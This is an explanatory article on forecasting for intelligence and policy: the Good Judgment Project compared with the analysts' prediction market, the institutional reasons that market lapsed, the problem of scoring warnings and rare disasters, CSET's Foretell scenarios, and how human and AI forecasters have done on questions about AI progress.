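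In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies about a 60% chance of the event. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament program at IARPA, and his colleagues compared it with the Good Judgment Project (GJP) on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, and found that the GJP's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

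That method combined forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they concede that its website had described the comparison imprecisely. No data show whether individual superforecasters were more accurate than individual analysts. Ignatius's source is also unclear, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

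Much of the gap may come from the GJP's formula for combining forecasts, which the analysts' market didn't use. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, points out that the GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that a plain average of the GJP's forecasts did notably worse. So volunteers from much the same pool did better than the analysts, about as well or worse, depending on how the project combined their forecasts. Goldstein and his colleagues picked the best-performing formula after seeing the results, but this matters less because several other GJP formulas came within 2% of it.

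*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a test in which prediction markets and team-based polls were statistically tied, so markets aren't always the weaker method. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger crowds under both methods. The analysts' market may have had too few trades, a common problem on a classified network with limited membership. There are other possible explanations. The GJP paid its volunteers, some analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialty, and people tend to overrate information because it is secret.

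Nobody has applied the GJP's formula to the analysts' forecasts, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain. It is still impressive that volunteers with public information could match a market of professionals with classified information, but this falls far short of showing that the volunteers' judgment was 30% better.

The comparison also leaves out the intelligence reports themselves. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked readers to turn the wording of 41 reports into probabilities, and found that the analysts' market was more accurate. David Mandel objected in *Too soon to tell* (2019) that the market's users had chosen to take part, received clear feedback and could update their forecasts, while report writers often couldn't. The readers' average scores also ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and those who were better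 forecasters reportedly made the reports look more accurate, so the study partly measured the readers' own forecasting skill.

### Why US agencies let the market lapse

The analysts' prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it in that time. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent system wasn't a research agency's job. Funding expired in 2020. Agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to put the project's kind of forecasts into finished reports.

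The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programs and had worked in government for a median of 12 years. They sorted the answers under five possible explanations, and an answer could count toward more than one.

| Explanation | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics: no incentive to use the forecasts, no office in charge | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
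| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| People distrusted an unfamiliar method | 8% |

Some of the resistance was to accountability itself. One interviewee thought that mid-level officials would fear a system that "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another, a former analyst, had assumed the market's users were bored colleagues without a real job. Many interviewees thought that one senior champion could change this, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Sixty percent would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

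The percentages are rough. They come from answers to a question about how to help new forecasting programs survive, not about why the old ones had failed, and the researchers counted an answer if even one of them saw a connection. They also found most interviewees through contacts in forecasting, so committed opponents are probably underrepresented.

Perry World House (2022), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, designed a replacement with classified and unclassified versions. A central office, such as that of the Director of National Intelligence, would run it, giving the system a permanent owner. It would combine forecasters' stated probabilities instead of running a market, which would avoid the shortage of trades. The State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement had also used forecasting tournaments, which the think tank CNAS (2017) described in a case study.

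Britain built a cross-government forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics use it to forecast geopolitical events, debate them and have their accuracy tracked. Participants are anonymous, which should ease the fear of leaving a record of one's mistakes. But anonymity also makes it hard to count scores toward promotion, so the platform offers less accountability than Chang's experiment did. Its forecasts also may not change what ministers decide, since the American market was active but had little influence on the reports that leaders read.

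### Explanation and warning

Practitioners also make the more principled objection that an analyst's job is to explain what is happening and warn of what might happen, and that scoring draws attention to narrow questions with clear answers. One of the 25 interviewees complained that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Another said that major decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%.

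The Canadian data partly support this objection. Mandel and Barnes could score 39% of the 3,881 judgments in those reports. The rest included all the explanations and conditional forecasts, which are often what a policymaker choosing between options most needs.

Warnings are especially hard to score. Suppose an analyst gives a coup an 80% chance, the government acts on the warning, and no coup takes place. The analyst receives a very bad Brier score of 1.28, even though the warning may have been the most useful forecast of the year. The Brier score also barely penalizes some serious errors about rare disasters. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 1% when it is really 5%, the score will be only about 0.003 worse on average, although the error could leave the country badly unprepared.

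Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the usual objections to scoring, that it is impossible or unwise, are generally unfounded. They point out that without scores, nobody can tell whether the intelligence community deserves its reputation for error or has only been judged on a few famous failures. Samotin and colleagues want crowd forecasts to complement traditional analysis. Some of their interviewees suggested taking the questions from National Security Council requests, so that the scored questions would be ones policymakers had asked.

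The remark about 20% and 40% seems wrong as a general rule. If a precaution costs a quarter as much as the damage it would prevent, it is worth taking when the probability of that damage is 40% but not when it is 20%. The objection about warnings still stands, though. An agency can make a forecast conditional on the government doing nothing, but if the government then acts, the forecast can't be scored. The agency would still have to review the reasoning behind warnings, explanations and forecasts of rare disasters, which combined accountability allows.

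Recent American proposals mostly accept this division of labor. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (December 2024) were still urging the Director of National Intelligence's office to adopt crowd forecasting. Outside government, RAND (2025) runs a forecasting platform that gives policymakers written reasons along with the probabilities. Some of the interviewees had found such reasons missing from the analysts' market. The May 2026 RAND paper by Stebbins and colleagues likewise presents forecasting as a supporting discipline within the intelligence community's existing standards, not as a replacement for them.

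## Forecasting risks from AI and other technologies

Chang has talked about AI mainly as a tool for finding threats online. His company, Pyrra Technologies, collects close to 100 million posts a week from fringe social media sites and uses AI models to pick out violent or hateful ones. On the podcast NeedleStack, he explained that this is hard because a model that sorts a billion posts with 99% accuracy will still flag millions of harmless ones. If 10,000 of the posts are real threats, the model catches 9,900 of them but also flags about 10 million others, so only about one flagged post in a thousand is a threat. Pyrra therefore first discards posts that don't mention a subject of interest, such as the name of the customer's chief executive. It then ranks the rest, so people need to read only a handful.

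This is the kind of base-rate reasoning the GJP taught, but applied to posts people have already written. In *Addressing Online Threats*, a 2024 conference talk, Chang again discussed using AI to deal with dangerous content. He doesn't seem to have published anything that applies scored forecasting to the risks of AI or other new technologies, and other researchers have done that work.

### Turning a warning into a question

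The warning that AI will soon be able to break into well-defended networks can't be scored, because "soon" has no date and people could disagree about which networks count as well defended. A version that can be scored needs a test, a deadline and a judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated company networks for them to attack. Forecasters could be asked whether the institute will report that an AI model has broken into its next simulated network without human help within a year of the network's completion.

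Suppose one person forecasts a probability of 0.20 and another forecasts 0.70. If the institute reports such a break-in by the deadline, the first scores 1.28 and the second 0.18. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.08 and the second 0.98.

The exact wording of the question matters, though. Suppose a model does break in, but only because a setup error gave it extra access at the start. If the question specifies normal starting conditions, a strict judge might rule that the result doesn't count. The second forecaster would then get the worse score, with no change in what the model did or how well either person had reasoned.

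Even a carefully written question would leave out much of what makes the original warning worrying. A simulated network may have nobody defending it. A real attacker would also need a motive and a way to avoid getting caught, and might break in without doing serious harm. Further questions could cover the same network with defenders present, or confirmed attacks on real companies, though investigators may not always be able to tell whether an attacker used AI.

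### Foretell's scenarios

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried to address broad questions by asking many narrow ones in its forecasting project, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe the method in *Future Indices*. The method simplified a proposal by Tetlock, who wanted clusters of short-term questions that could each be scored and would together shift a larger debate.

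Governments already used scenarios to think about the future, but without assigning probabilities to them. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a war game about a respiratory epidemic in cities, which the US Naval War College held in September 2019, a few months before the coronavirus pandemic. The game identified the important decisions but gave officials no estimate of how likely such an epidemic was.

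Foretell began with three scenarios for 2025. In the first, US-China tensions had risen while the AI industry boomed. In the second, tensions had eased and the industry was booming with a remote, global workforce. In the third, tensions had risen, the economy had deteriorated, and AI companies depended more on defense money. The researchers broke each scenario into trends that should come before it, such as rising tensions, and found measures for each trend. About 1,000 volunteers, mostly graduate students, saw past figures for these measures and forecast future ones.

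The researchers then calculated how far each forecast departed from the historical trend. In 2019, trade between the US and China was $560 billion, $109 billion below the projection from earlier years. The volunteers expected $505 billion for 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The second gap is larger in dollars but less surprising, because the unusual 2019 figure had made the trend harder to project. The researchers therefore divided each gap by the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which they would expect the figure to fall if the trend continued. The interval was $71 billion for 2019 and $156 billion for 2021, which gave adjusted gaps of 1.5 and 0.9.

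They combined trade with three other measures of tension. Visas for highly accomplished Chinese workers scored 1.1, unfavorable American opinion of China 0.5, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0. The average of the four is 0.6 with equal weights, but it would be 0.8 if trade had half the weight and the airspace measure a tenth.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions and rising Pentagon investment in AI were the most likely. The evidence on investment was thin, because its two measures departed from the trend by only 0.4 and 0, both within the range of past variation. The researchers didn't calculate a figure for each scenario, since they had too few measures and a second round of averaging would have magnified the errors. That was sensible, but it meant that nobody could score the scenarios when 2025 arrived. The assumption that falling trade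 is a step toward an AI industry that depends on defense contracts is also much harder to test than a forecast of trade itself.

The method may still be useful when officials disagree about which scenario is coming. If they agree on what to do in each one, they can watch the same indicators and act when enough of them move.

Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, announced that a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs would run Foretell's successor, with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and questions set by US policymakers. RAND relaunched the platform in September 2024, aiming to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US government policy. RAND was still running it in 2025, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive of 409 questions,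 298 of them scored, and about 201,000 forecasts by 3,433 people.

### How forecasters have done on AI

The most useful test of skilled forecasters on AI so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, which asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and many shorter-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known. Four were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups badly underestimated it. The table shows the average probability they gave to the actual outcomes.

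| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad had been a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% would have scored 1.91, close to the worst possible score of 2, and 8.6% would have scored 1.67. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

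Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on the climate questions and less accurate on AI. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

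Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions involved unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

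### Long horizons and rare disasters

The same tournament included questions about threats as far ahead as 2100, and there is good reason to doubt that the GJP's success carries over to such forecasts. The GJP's questions usually closed within months, so participants could learn from one set of results before tackling the next, but people forecasting events in 2100 get no such feedback.

Forecasters have few comparable cases from which to estimate a base rate for advanced AI, and it isn't obvious what to compare it with. Someone who picks earlier technologies that changed the economy over decades will get a very different answer from someone who extends the recent trend in AI benchmarks.

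Scoring normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it can't do so for human extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores. Suppose two people put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 10% and 1%. If it doesn't, they score 0.02 and 0.0002, and the second looks better. Since only survival can ever be scored, forecasters get the best score by putting the risk at zero, whatever it really is. Lesser catastrophes don't have this problem, but they may be so rare that scores take decades to separate a good forecaster from a complacent one.

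Forecasts of AI can also change what people do, just as a warning of a coup can. If a forecast alarms governments into slowing AI down, we'll never learn whether it was right.

Tetlock proposed scoring shorter-range forecasts while waiting for long-range ones to resolve. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack within ten years at 40% and another puts it at 5%. They agree on five near-term signs, each twice as likely to appear if such an attack is coming as if it isn't. If all five appear, and they are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 32. The first person should then raise their estimate to 96% and the second to 63%, so they would still disagree, but both would think an attack more likely than not.

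The weakness is that the signs may not be independent. AI's abilities often improve together, so five good test results may provide little more evidence than one. The two people would also have to agree in advance on what each sign meant, which may be harder than forecasting whether it will appear.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no support for trusting the best short-term forecasters more on long-term risks. The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This is weak evidence because there were only 38 short-term questions, many of them not about AI. The next batch of outcomes will come in 2030. Because artificial general intelligence is a vague concept, one of the questions depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

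### AI systems as forecasters

AI may also change who does the forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best language model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. A linear extrapolation suggested that the models would catch up around November 2026. They seem to have done so slightly early. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

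Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the GJP had found that both teamwork and updating improve accuracy. The institute concedes that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, and a system that copies the market can score very well without adding anything.

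Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, compares ten of the site's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment's article cited Metaculus for the claim that the site's professionals led every contest "by a large margin", which was true of the 2024 and 2025 contests but not of the two in 2026.

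The best individual human forecasters still have an edge over AI. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks AI forecasters are close to human performance, which he didn't think a year earlier. He works with a company that makes them.

The bots' makers use several methods that worked for the GJP. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 contest combined several forecasts. Among the top 15, 40% calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7% of the lower-ranked half of the winners. The makers reported their own methods, and those who used base rates may have been more careful in other ways, but the difference fits what Chang and his co-authors found in people.

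Foretell's designers thought the method needed many more questions and forecasters to reach its potential. Cheap, accurate bots would remove that obstacle. An agency could have bots update thousands of indicators every day, but it would first need to test them on questions that no public market covers, because it most needs help with those and the bots would have no market price to copy.
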